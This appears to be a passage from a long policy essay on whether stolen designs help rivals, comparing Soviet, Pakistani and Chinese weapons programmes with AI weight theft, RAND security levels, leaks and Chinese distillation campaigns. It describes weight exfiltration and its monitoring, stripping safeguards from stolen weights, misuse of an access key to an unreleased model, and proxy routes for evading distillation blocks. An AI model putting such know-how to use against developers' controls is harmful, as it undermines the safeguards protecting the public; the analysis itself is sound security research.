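Fuchs could not supply plutonium, which the Soviet Union had to make from uranium in its own reactors. In 1945 Soviet teams found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in occupied Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, estimated that this had saved about a year on the first reactor, which is as much time as some estimates say Fuchs's information saved. The first reactor built to produce plutonium in quantity started up in June 1948, three years after Fuchs described the bomb, and the test came 14 months later. Soviet scientists therefore had the design but very little plutonium for most of the time between the theft and the test.

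### Skill that documents leave out

Dean also said that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi use the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing the bomb. If they are right, such a group might matter more than its files.

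They conclude that the world could partly uninvent nuclear weapons. If design work stopped and the last designers trained no successors, a later generation would have to do something closer to reinventing the bomb than copying it. A foreign thief is in much the same position, with the archive but without the people who wrote it. In a line quoted by War on the Rocks, Ashton Carter, a former US defense secretary, and his co-authors similarly wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

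But people who lack a skill can learn it. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory ran the Nth Country Experiment, in which three young physicists tried to design a bomb from unclassified sources. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory chose them because they didn't know the subject. They came up with a credible design in under three years. The experiment is good evidence that physicists can learn to design a bomb, but almost none about whether they could manufacture one, because they never had to produce plutonium or build the device.

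States can also hire or capture people with the skill. After the Second World War the Soviet Union held an Austrian engineer, Gernot Zippe, who helped develop a centrifuge for enriching uranium. Zippe went home in 1956 without notes and rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia. European companies developed the design further, and in the 1970s A. Q. Khan stole the improved design for Pakistan.

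### Pakistan's centrifuges

The case of A. Q. Khan is the strongest evidence that stolen plans can be useful. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco in 1972 and translated some of its centrifuge documents. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and, just as usefully, the names of the firms that supplied the parts.

A uranium centrifuge spins so fast that a small flaw in the rotor can destroy it, and Pakistan could not make all the parts precisely enough. It could buy them, because export rules covered complete centrifuges much better than components. Pakistani agents ordered rotor tubes from the Netherlands, vacuum valves and gas-handling equipment from Switzerland, and electrical inverters from Britain. The suppliers had already used their tacit skill to make these parts, so Pakistani engineers had to learn how to assemble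 and operate the centrifuges, but not how to make every component. By the mid-1980s, about ten years after the theft, Pakistan could produce weapons-grade uranium. It also had outside help with the weapon, reportedly including a Chinese bomb design.

Khan's network later sold the same technology to Iran and Libya, and the results in Pakistan, Iran and Libya differed too much for the drawings alone to explain. Iran acquired centrifuge drawings in 1987 and announced its first enriched uranium from a cascade, a set of linked centrifuges, in 2006, after interruptions that were partly diplomatic. Libya began buying centrifuges and components in the 1990s and gave up its programme in 2003 without a working enrichment plant. Pakistan had bought early, while European suppliers were still easy to buy from, and it had Khan himself and a large team of engineers.

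### Chinese engines and fighters

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, *International Security*, 2019) argues that rising complexity has made weapons much harder to imitate. Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* within a few years. After 1945 the Soviet Union could still copy the American B-29 bomber and Rolls-Royce's Nene jet engine. The Nene, which Weiss counts among the Soviet successes, powered the MiG-15 fighter. A modern fighter has many more components, and each can interfere with others in ways that engineers discover only by building and testing. On this account, an imitator saves little time or money by starting from someone else's design.

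Engines leave particularly little room for error. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), the Gillis point out that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter such as the F-35. The turbine blades work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, and survive only because of internal cooling and very careful casting. An engineer with a stolen drawing would know the shape of a blade but would still lack the experience needed to cast thousands of them without a hidden flaw.

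China had much more than drawings to work from. Starting in the 1990s, it assembled Russian Su-27 fighters, built its own versions, and modelled the J-15 carrier fighter on a prototype bought from Ukraine. In 2019 it still relied on Russian engines for many of its best aircraft, including early J-20 stealth fighters, and the Gillis counted the J-15's engine among that fighter's problems. New J-20s have since flown with the Chinese WS-10 engine, whose development began in the 1980s. China did learn to build a modern fighter engine, but it took about three decades, and American engine makers had advanced by a generation in the meantime.

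Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh criticised the argument in an exchange with the Gillis, which *International Security* published as *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019). *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), a column in The Diplomat, accepted the argument for very advanced systems but objected that much of the military technology that spreads, such as cruise missiles, is considerably easier to master. A rival that cannot match a stealth fighter may still be able to build enough missiles to destroy it on the ground.

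Earlier testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, gave espionage more credit. It attributed China's better weapons mainly to improved manufacturing combined with foreign components and technology, which China obtained through both trade and spying. This is compatible with much of what the Gillis say, because stolen designs become more valuable as the thief's factories improve, and China's were improving quickly.

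### What decided the outcomes

| Case | Could the state buy the parts? | Did skilled people move? | Did the target keep advancing? | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet computers | Some, often by smuggling | A few | Yes, fast | Seven to eight years behind IBM, with no lasting catch-up |
| Soviet bomb | Mostly no, though it seized uranium | Some German specialists | Not in a way that mattered | About four years from the stolen design |
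| Pakistani centrifuges | Yes, from Europe | Yes, Khan himself | Not in a way that mattered | About ten years |
| Chinese fighter engines | Whole engines, from Russia | Some | Yes, more slowly | About three decades to a modern engine |

The most important difference is whether the copier had to keep up with the leader. A plutonium bomb of 1945 design was still devastating in 1949, and Pakistan had no need to match Urenco's latest centrifuge, but a computer seven years behind IBM's was a poor one. For the same reason, keeping a rival from gaining one dangerous AI capability is harder than staying ahead of that rival.

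Buying parts comes next, because it let Pakistan skip the learning that took China so long. The evidence on recruiting experts is more mixed. Two former members of the Rosenberg spy ring set up the modern Soviet microelectronics industry, according to Weiss, but it still fell behind. China's recruitment of engineers from ASML and foreign chip factories should speed up its learning, but those engineers still need suppliers, materials and a factory where they can practise.

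Four famous cases cannot establish a general rule. Historians know about Fuchs and Khan because their thefts had major consequences, while thefts of plans that were never used are rarely written about. The Soviet failure in computing also had causes unrelated to copying. The CIA listed production quotas, secrecy between institutes, and officials' fear that computers might help opponents of the regime. So a different economy might have done far more with the same documents.

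East Germany provides a more systematic test. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) compared the information that East German informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989 with productivity in different sectors. They estimate that without this espionage the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. A few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gain, and sectors already close to the West German frontier benefited most.

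That last finding is a reason not to judge China's prospects by the Soviet record. Soviet microprocessor output was at most a hundredth of the non-communist world's, whereas SMIC alone has over 5% of the world's contract chipmaking and a huge civilian market at home. SMIC could probably make much better use of a stolen process recipe than Soviet factories did.

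## Model weights: what theft would give and how well they are guarded

A thief who stole a model's weights would need little more than chips to use them, whereas a stolen process recipe is worth little without a factory. The thief would also avoid the cost of training, which reportedly came to $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The thief would still need the model's architecture (how its parts connect), but might be able to infer it from the weights.

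The thief would also escape the developer's restrictions. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, anyone holding the weights could strip out the safeguards trained into them and pass on an unrestricted version. Other safeguards are separate programs on the company's servers. Anthropic sells one model, Fable 5, to the general public and, because of its hacking ability, offers another, Mythos 5, only by invitation. The two have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the company's document by the security blog rud.is. They differ in how much the blocking programs around them cover, so anyone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos.

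The owner may never notice the copying, but defenders can use one physical property of the file, its size. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, puts the file for a leading model at several terabytes. If hardware capped outgoing traffic at 1 megabit per second, sending 4 terabytes would take about a year instead of hours.

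A company can't set the cap on outgoing data too low, because it has to send customers their answers. Researchers therefore want to check that the data is what the model produced. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes such a check, meant to make covert copying take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Anthropic built a prototype of a similar system in 2026.

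This kind of protection doesn't work for a training method, which Toner notes may amount to a single sentence in an internal message. RAND also considers weights easier to protect than architecture, which an engineer can memorize and take elsewhere. Weights are therefore easier to guard than most of an AI company's secrets, even though they are the most valuable thing a thief could copy.

### RAND's five security levels

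Most discussion of how well to guard model weights uses a scale from the same 2024 RAND study. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from AI companies, and listed 38 ways to reach a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts helped score how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker each should stop.

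| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every door at random | Multifactor login, ordinary cloud security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights on servers only, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that lets staff use weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
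| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount over 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top-secret material, eight layers |

RAND says a system at any of the first four security levels would "likely" stop the attackers that level is designed to stop. For the fifth level, SL5, it says only that this claim is plausible. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. It also thought that off-the-shelf products could not protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

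The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but agreed less about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's highest-priority operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, while others considered such a large cut unnecessary or unworkable.

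A group that includes security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic has since drafted a standard for SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft puts the weights in enclaves, each inside a single facility, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Larger transfers would use encrypted drives, which might rule out training one model across several sites.

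Much of this cannot be added quickly. The buildings need shielding against stray radio signals, and the chips need security features that take years to develop. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some protections still depend on the host computer's processor. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Although model weights are the easiest AI input to copy, guarding them would thus depend on slow work on buildings and hardware.

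### Where the laboratories stand

No leading laboratory claims to be able to stop the best state attackers. According to rud.is, Anthropic said in August 2026 that its protections were meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown software flaws. It added that no developer of the most capable models could protect against those attackers. This puts Anthropic's protections at about SL3 at best on RAND's scale, since SL3 is supposed to cover insiders. The company listed ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to weights, but it redacted caveats on six of them.

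Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 once models can stand in for the world's leading weapons specialists or automate the work of large research teams. The company says it cannot commit to this alone, because less careful rivals would set the pace of AI development if it stopped to build defences. Earlier versions of the policy were stricter and, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, included a promise to pause development if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place.

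If Anthropic's forecast is right, the most valuable models may arrive before the defences meant for them. The company thinks its AI systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but its target for a major hardening of its internal systems is July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure how much the security would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

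Google DeepMind's framework recommends SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do, and reserves SL4 for when AI research hardly needs humans. AI Lab Watch, a critic of the companies, complains that the plan has no details and that DeepMind repeatedly calls it a recommendation. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also have safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security among the elements shared by the twelve policies it compares.

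Nearly all of this information comes from the companies themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' security claims are accurate. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a series of "cybersecurity blunders" at Anthropic in 2026 as evidence of a low baseline of security. But Anthropic has published a good deal about its own weaknesses, and a competitor's failure to disclose weaknesses isn't evidence that it has fewer.

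### What thieves are known to have taken

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by an international group of experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025.

However, weights have leaked. In March 2023, LLaMA appeared online while Meta was sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model whose performance came close to GPT-4's. RAND counts at least one of these, and arguably both, as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. Neither company could remove the copies already on other people's computers.

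Other thefts came close to the weights. Toner describes an attacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google, copied large numbers of confidential files in 2022 and 2023, many of them about AI chips. In January 2026 Ding became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act. That April, hackers took 4 terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies. The stolen data was about as large as a frontier model's weights, so size alone would not have stopped these hackers from taking a model.

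Also in April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, which the company had not generally released. Anthropic closed the route the day it found out and said that nobody had accessed the weights, according to rud.is. Because the contractors could use the model but not copy it, Anthropic was able to end their access completely.

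The former officials who testified to the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 argued mainly from China's motives and record. In its account of the hearing, Defense One notes that US officials have several times concluded that China stole data on military aircraft. On AI, it cites accusations of distillation but no theft of a model. Frank Cilluffo wanted to rethink counterintelligence because the government is no longer the only holder of important secrets. Seth Jones, a former Special Operations Command official now at CSIS, said many US states were poorly equipped to track Chinese spying.

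The lack of known thefts is better evidence that criminals have not stolen models than that intelligence services have not. Criminals would probably try to sell a stolen model or post it online, and somebody would notice, so the absence of such cases is fair evidence that few have succeeded. An intelligence service would keep the theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND adds that most advanced intruders remain in a system for years before anyone finds them. A theft in 2025 could therefore easily still be secret.

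Several Chinese companies have gone to great trouble to collect the outputs of American models for distillation, which would make little sense if they could run those models themselves. This is some indirect evidence that no large theft of weights has reached them. It is weaker evidence about China's intelligence services, which might keep a stolen model for hacking or weapons research without sharing it with companies.

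### What the thief could do with the file

A shortage of chips would limit a thief more for some uses of a stolen model than for others. The estimates below assume a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, that uses 100 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). They also assume Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The estimates are rough, and a different model or better software could easily change them severalfold.

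| Use | H100 chips |
|---|---|
| Run one copy | 16 |
| Fine-tune the whole model | About 200, for hours or days |
| Serve a million people who chat with it | About 700 |
| Serve a million people who use it as an agent all day | About 70,000 |
| Train a successor | About 29,000, for 100 days |

Running one copy of the model would take about 16 chips. Thirteen can barely hold the file, as calculated earlier, but chips usually come in servers of eight, and two servers leave some memory for the model's work. A 4-terabyte file would need about 64 chips. At $30,000 per chip, the hardware would cost roughly $500,000 for the smaller file and $2 million for the larger one.

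**Serving users.** Each token takes about 200 billion operations, two for every parameter in use. An H100 can perform about a million billion operations per second, and a busy service might achieve a tenth of that, or 500 tokens per second per chip. If each of a million people needs 10,000 tokens a day, the average load is about 116,000 tokens per second. Handling three times that load in busy hours would take about 700 chips. At RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, running costs for this traffic would be below $50,000 a day. People who leave agents writing software all day might use a hundred times as many tokens and so need a hundred times as many chips.

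**Fine-tuning** means training a finished model a bit more, for instance to remove its refusals or teach it a specialist task. The usual method needs around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, more than running the model does, so fine-tuning the whole model takes about 200 chips. Those chips could process a billion tokens of new examples in a few hours. Other methods train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged, which doesn't take many more chips than running the model.

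**Training a successor** would take far more compute. A run of 10^26 operations, with each chip at 40% of its top speed, would occupy 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and the developer would need more chips for preliminary experiments. Stolen weights would help with some of this, because the thief could have the model write training data and code. But the weights contain no record of failed experiments, and the thief would still have to obtain the chips.

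Running a few copies would take a negligible share of the 4.6 million AI chips that CSIS projected for China, and export controls could not plausibly keep that hardware from an intelligence service or a weapons laboratory. The shortage does limit commercial use. If 100 million Chinese workers relied on agents all day, they would need about 7 million H100s, more than CSIS's estimate for the whole country. This supports Heim's argument on ChinaTalk that a shortage of chips holds back a whole industry.

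Research falls between these cases. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of the best models to come increasingly from research inside the laboratory rather than from serving customers. On the assumptions above, 1,000 chips could run 10,000 agents around the clock, each producing 50 tokens per second. A thief could certainly find 1,000 chips. But the agents would have to compete with everyone else for the chips to test their ideas, so the shortage would slow the testing.

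### How quickly stolen weights lose their value

Companies replace their best models every few months. In April 2026, Toner named Claude 4.7 and GPT-5.4 among the frontier models. By August, Anthropic had Mythos 5 and OpenAI had GPT-5.6. A spy who spent a year getting into a laboratory to steal a particular model would probably find it out of date.

One way to measure the loss is by the cost of training an equally good model later. If the compute required halves every eight months, as Egan estimates, matching a $200 million model would cost $100 million after eight months and $25 million after two years. The estimates Barnett cites imply a halving time of two to eight months. By this measure, most of what a thief saves is gone within two years, and possibly within six months.

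This matters less if an intruder stays hidden in a laboratory's network and can take each new model as it appears. A stolen model also keeps its abilities when a better one comes out, so one that can help design a weapon today will still be able to in three years. Hacking is a partial exception, because defenders can use newer models to find and repair the flaws that the stolen one can exploit.

Openly released models raise a different doubt about the value of theft, because anyone can download them legally. The best of them come from Chinese companies and in late 2026 are some months behind the best closed models, though rud.is rates one of them, GLM 5.3, equal to Mythos 5. Either way, a thief who wants a model for ordinary work gains at most a few months, which seems a poor return on an operation that could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The warning in *AI Security Priorities* that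 theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage" looks too strong for most uses.

But these comparisons cover only models that people outside the company can test. Anthropic held Mythos back from general release until it had safeguards ready, and a thief inside the network could have stolen it before then. The gap between what a spy could steal and what anyone can download is therefore wider than public tests show, by however long companies withhold their best models.

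The gap between closed and open models also limits what good security can achieve. Even if a laboratory kept out every spy, it would protect a model's abilities only until an open model matched them, which currently takes months. To keep a dangerous ability scarce for longer, governments would also have to persuade developers of open models, most of whom are in China, not to release models that have it.

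## Training methods and model outputs: what leaks without a break-in

Developers of open models catch up within months partly because they can get much of what they need without stealing it. AI companies publish some of their methods, researchers take others to new jobs, and anyone who pays to use a model can keep its answers. Better security for the weights doesn't prevent these leaks.

### Papers and job moves

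Eight Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and by 2023 all eight had left the company. A later improvement was even easier to pass on. Until 2022, developers trained models that were too large for the amount of text they used. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats this as the one mistake in training settings that were otherwise always close to the best available. DeepMind researchers then published a better ratio, roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter, which every competitor could apply at once.

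Companies now publish less about their best models, but their staff still move between employers. California, home to most of the leading American developers, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Chinese companies also recruit from American developers. In 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, became chief AI scientist at Tencent. There is no sign that either broke any rule. But a researcher who remembers which approaches failed can save a new employer months of experiments, and outsiders cannot measure how much knowledge spreads this way.

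### How distillation works

Distillation turns ordinary use of one model, the teacher, into training material for another, the student. It has four steps:

1. **Prompts.** The developer decides which skill the student should learn and writes thousands of questions or tasks that call for it, often with a model's help.
2. **Collection.** Software sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the answers. The developer also wants the reasoning behind them. Companies often hide a model's raw reasoning, so the prompts may ask the teacher to write out its steps.
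3. **Filtering.** The developer discards refusals, duplicates and wrong answers. Computer code is easy to check, because the developer can run it.
4. **Training.** The student's weights change until it tends to write what the teacher wrote.

In the last step, the student assigns a probability *p* to each token in the teacher's answer, given everything before it, and the penalty for that token is −ln *p*. The penalty is 1.61 if the student gave the token a probability of 0.2, and 0.22 if it gave 0.8. Training lowers the average penalty over the stored answers.

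The form of distillation that Google researchers popularised in 2015 trains the student model on the probabilities that the teacher model gave to every possible next token, including those that don't appear in its output. A paying customer usually sees only the output text, so a company that distils a rival's model gets less information from each answer and needs more answers.

A developer may not need many outputs from another company's model to train its own. For an investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages. They used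 these to further train a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach appealed to developers short of computing power because they could get repeated use out of one expensive query.

Alibaba's model had already learned most of what it knew from ordinary text, and the examples taught it to use that knowledge better. Distillation is generally good at transferring a way of working through problems, a style of answering, or skill at a particular task, such as planning the work of several AI agents. It can't transfer facts that never appear in the teacher's answers, and it doesn't give the student the teacher's architecture or training methods. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, said getting a model to produce the right output is fairly easy but teaching it the reasoning is much harder, according to TechRadar's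 *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*.

Cheung was describing work by Chinese military researchers. Another Reuters investigation, carried by MyJoyOnline, found that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army widely use distillation to make small, specialised models that run on local hardware. TechRadar concludes that distillation doesn't need the chips that export controls withhold, because someone else has already paid to train the original model. That is true of small models with narrow jobs, but a company that wants a general rival to the best American models still has to train a very large student model. AsiaOne notes that distillation doesn't remove the need for advanced computing power.

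### The September 2026 advisory

The US government's most detailed accusation is the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. They also said that the Chinese government probably knew.

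American AI companies do not offer their models to customers in China, so the campaigns needed indirect routes. According to the agencies, the companies behind the campaigns sent requests through cloud providers, resellers whose systems strip out details about the user, and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. If a provider blocked one route, software switched to another. The companies also tested the quality of the answers in case the provider had begun to degrade them deliberately.

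The agencies recommend that countermeasure. They want American companies to watch for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The last measure means that a company will give worse answers to any paying customer it wrongly suspects.

The advisory's boldest claim about the companies is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy". It supports this with lists of the American models that each company used, but some of the dates are inconsistent.

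| Student model | First released | Teachers on the agencies' list | Teachers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | December 2024 and January 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | As above | Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 | February to May 2025 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | As above | Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July to September 2025 |
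| MiniMax M2 | October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 |

At least eight of the twelve teacher models listed for DeepSeek came out after R1, so they cannot have helped to train the original models. DeepSeek released updated versions of both under similar names during 2025, the last of them in December, and the agencies may have meant those. But the agencies date the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, and GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 did not come out until August or September. The MiniMax list has the same problem. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates Gemini 3 Pro to 18 November 2025, about three weeks after M2 appeared. The most likely explanation is careless drafting. These discrepancies don't show that the campaigns never happened, but they make the lists poor evidence of how much any particular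 Chinese model owes to distillation.

The claim about Kimi K3 is possible, but the schedule would have been tight. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, which left at most 37 days to collect answers, filter them and train. That is too short to build a large model from scratch, but a company with a nearly finished model could have fine-tuned it on the answers, which can take only hours.

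The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report had already said that the figure covers only the final run, not earlier research or failed experiments. Buying 10 billion tokens of answers would have added only $150,000 at $15 per million tokens, the list price for output from Claude Sonnet 4. The figure also leaves out the much larger sum that American developers spent to build models capable of giving those answers.

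### The core of the strategy, or one factor among several

In February 2026 Anthropic publicly attributed over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies: more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described campaigns using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*.

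If the average exchange were 1,000 tokens, Anthropic's total would be about 16 billion tokens, which agrees with the agencies' "billions". DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, roughly 900 times as many. Distilled answers therefore make up a tiny part of a large model's training data. They could still account for much of its ability, since developers use them in the last stages of training, when a few thousand good examples can change how a model behaves. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges look too few to be the core of any model's training, although Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own models.

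An American official who knew about U.S.-Chinese talks in Chengdu in July told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side had an interest in its answer. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers, who were not part of this dispute, warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

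ByteDance seems to be an exception to the agencies' broader statement that China's AI sector has turned to distillation. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* reports that the company has banned distilling rivals' models since 2023. The account comes from anonymous insiders, so it is better evidence of the company's policy than of its practice. ByteDance also gets data from its large consumer apps, which smaller developers such as Moonshot lack.

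Beijing has both rejected the accusations and defended distillation, and the two responses are hard to reconcile. In July the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). After the advisory appeared, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique used worldwide and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The foreign ministry attributed China's AI progress to self-reliance but did not dispute any of the allegations against particular companies, as Stan (2026) points out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. In Chengdu, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against real intellectual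 property theft, but they promised nothing specific.

The ministry's best argument is that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. The 37 days between Fable 5 and Kimi K3 support this for the bulk of K3's training. The charge of double standards also has some merit, because American developers do use Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American products built on them. But the developers of those models released them openly for others to use, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

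The evidence suggests that several Chinese companies have distilled American models on a large scale, in breach of the terms of use, and that this has probably saved them months on particular skills such as writing software. Nobody has published an experiment measuring how much time this saved, such as training the same model with and without the American models' answers.

### How much comes from ideas and how much from chips

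If distillation explains only part of the narrowing gap, better training methods are the obvious candidate to explain much of the rest. Researchers measure the effect of these methods in several ways and get very different numbers.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 a score of 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. That is about 80-fold a year, much faster than the average. The rate varies greatly by test, and studies cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the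 yearly fall at 3-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 24-fold on another.

These are prices for running models, and they reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers as well as better methods. They are also measured on a fixed task, but buyers change what they use models for. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the quality-adjusted price of AI services only about halved each year, and that the cost of a completed task stopped falling because newer models use many more tokens per task.

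For export controls, the more relevant number is the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this compute falls about sixfold a year, halving roughly every four and a half months. Egan's eight-month figure is equivalent to less than threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a fall of between 16-fold and 60-fold a year by tracking the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

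A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the MIRI post objected that the result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Without them, the commenter expected something close to older estimates. The objection is good if the aim is to measure how fast the best methods improve. A country trying to catch up may care more about the faster rate, because it only has to match the leading models' ability and can do so more efficiently. But part of that rate may come from distillation. A model trained on another model's answers needs less training compute of its own, so its developer appears to have found a better method.

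Evidence from inside a leading AI company suggests that ideas matter more to AI progress than most outsiders had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. China's largest AI companies are well able to carry out training runs of that size.

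The disclosure alarmed people who want governments to limit AI by monitoring large training runs. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user feared that unmonitored clusters might already be big enough to be dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan had written about most of the year's Claude models and that the strongest, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more compute.

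Yet Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with the rest, because researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

progress in methods ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A laboratory with the same researchers as the leader but a third of the compute would progress at about 61% (3^−0.45) of the leader's speed. The exponents are one analyst's assumption, so this is only a rough estimate. A lack of compute also seems to have slowed the field in the past. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that many essential ideas existed long before anyone had the computing power to test them.

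### How long a method stays secret

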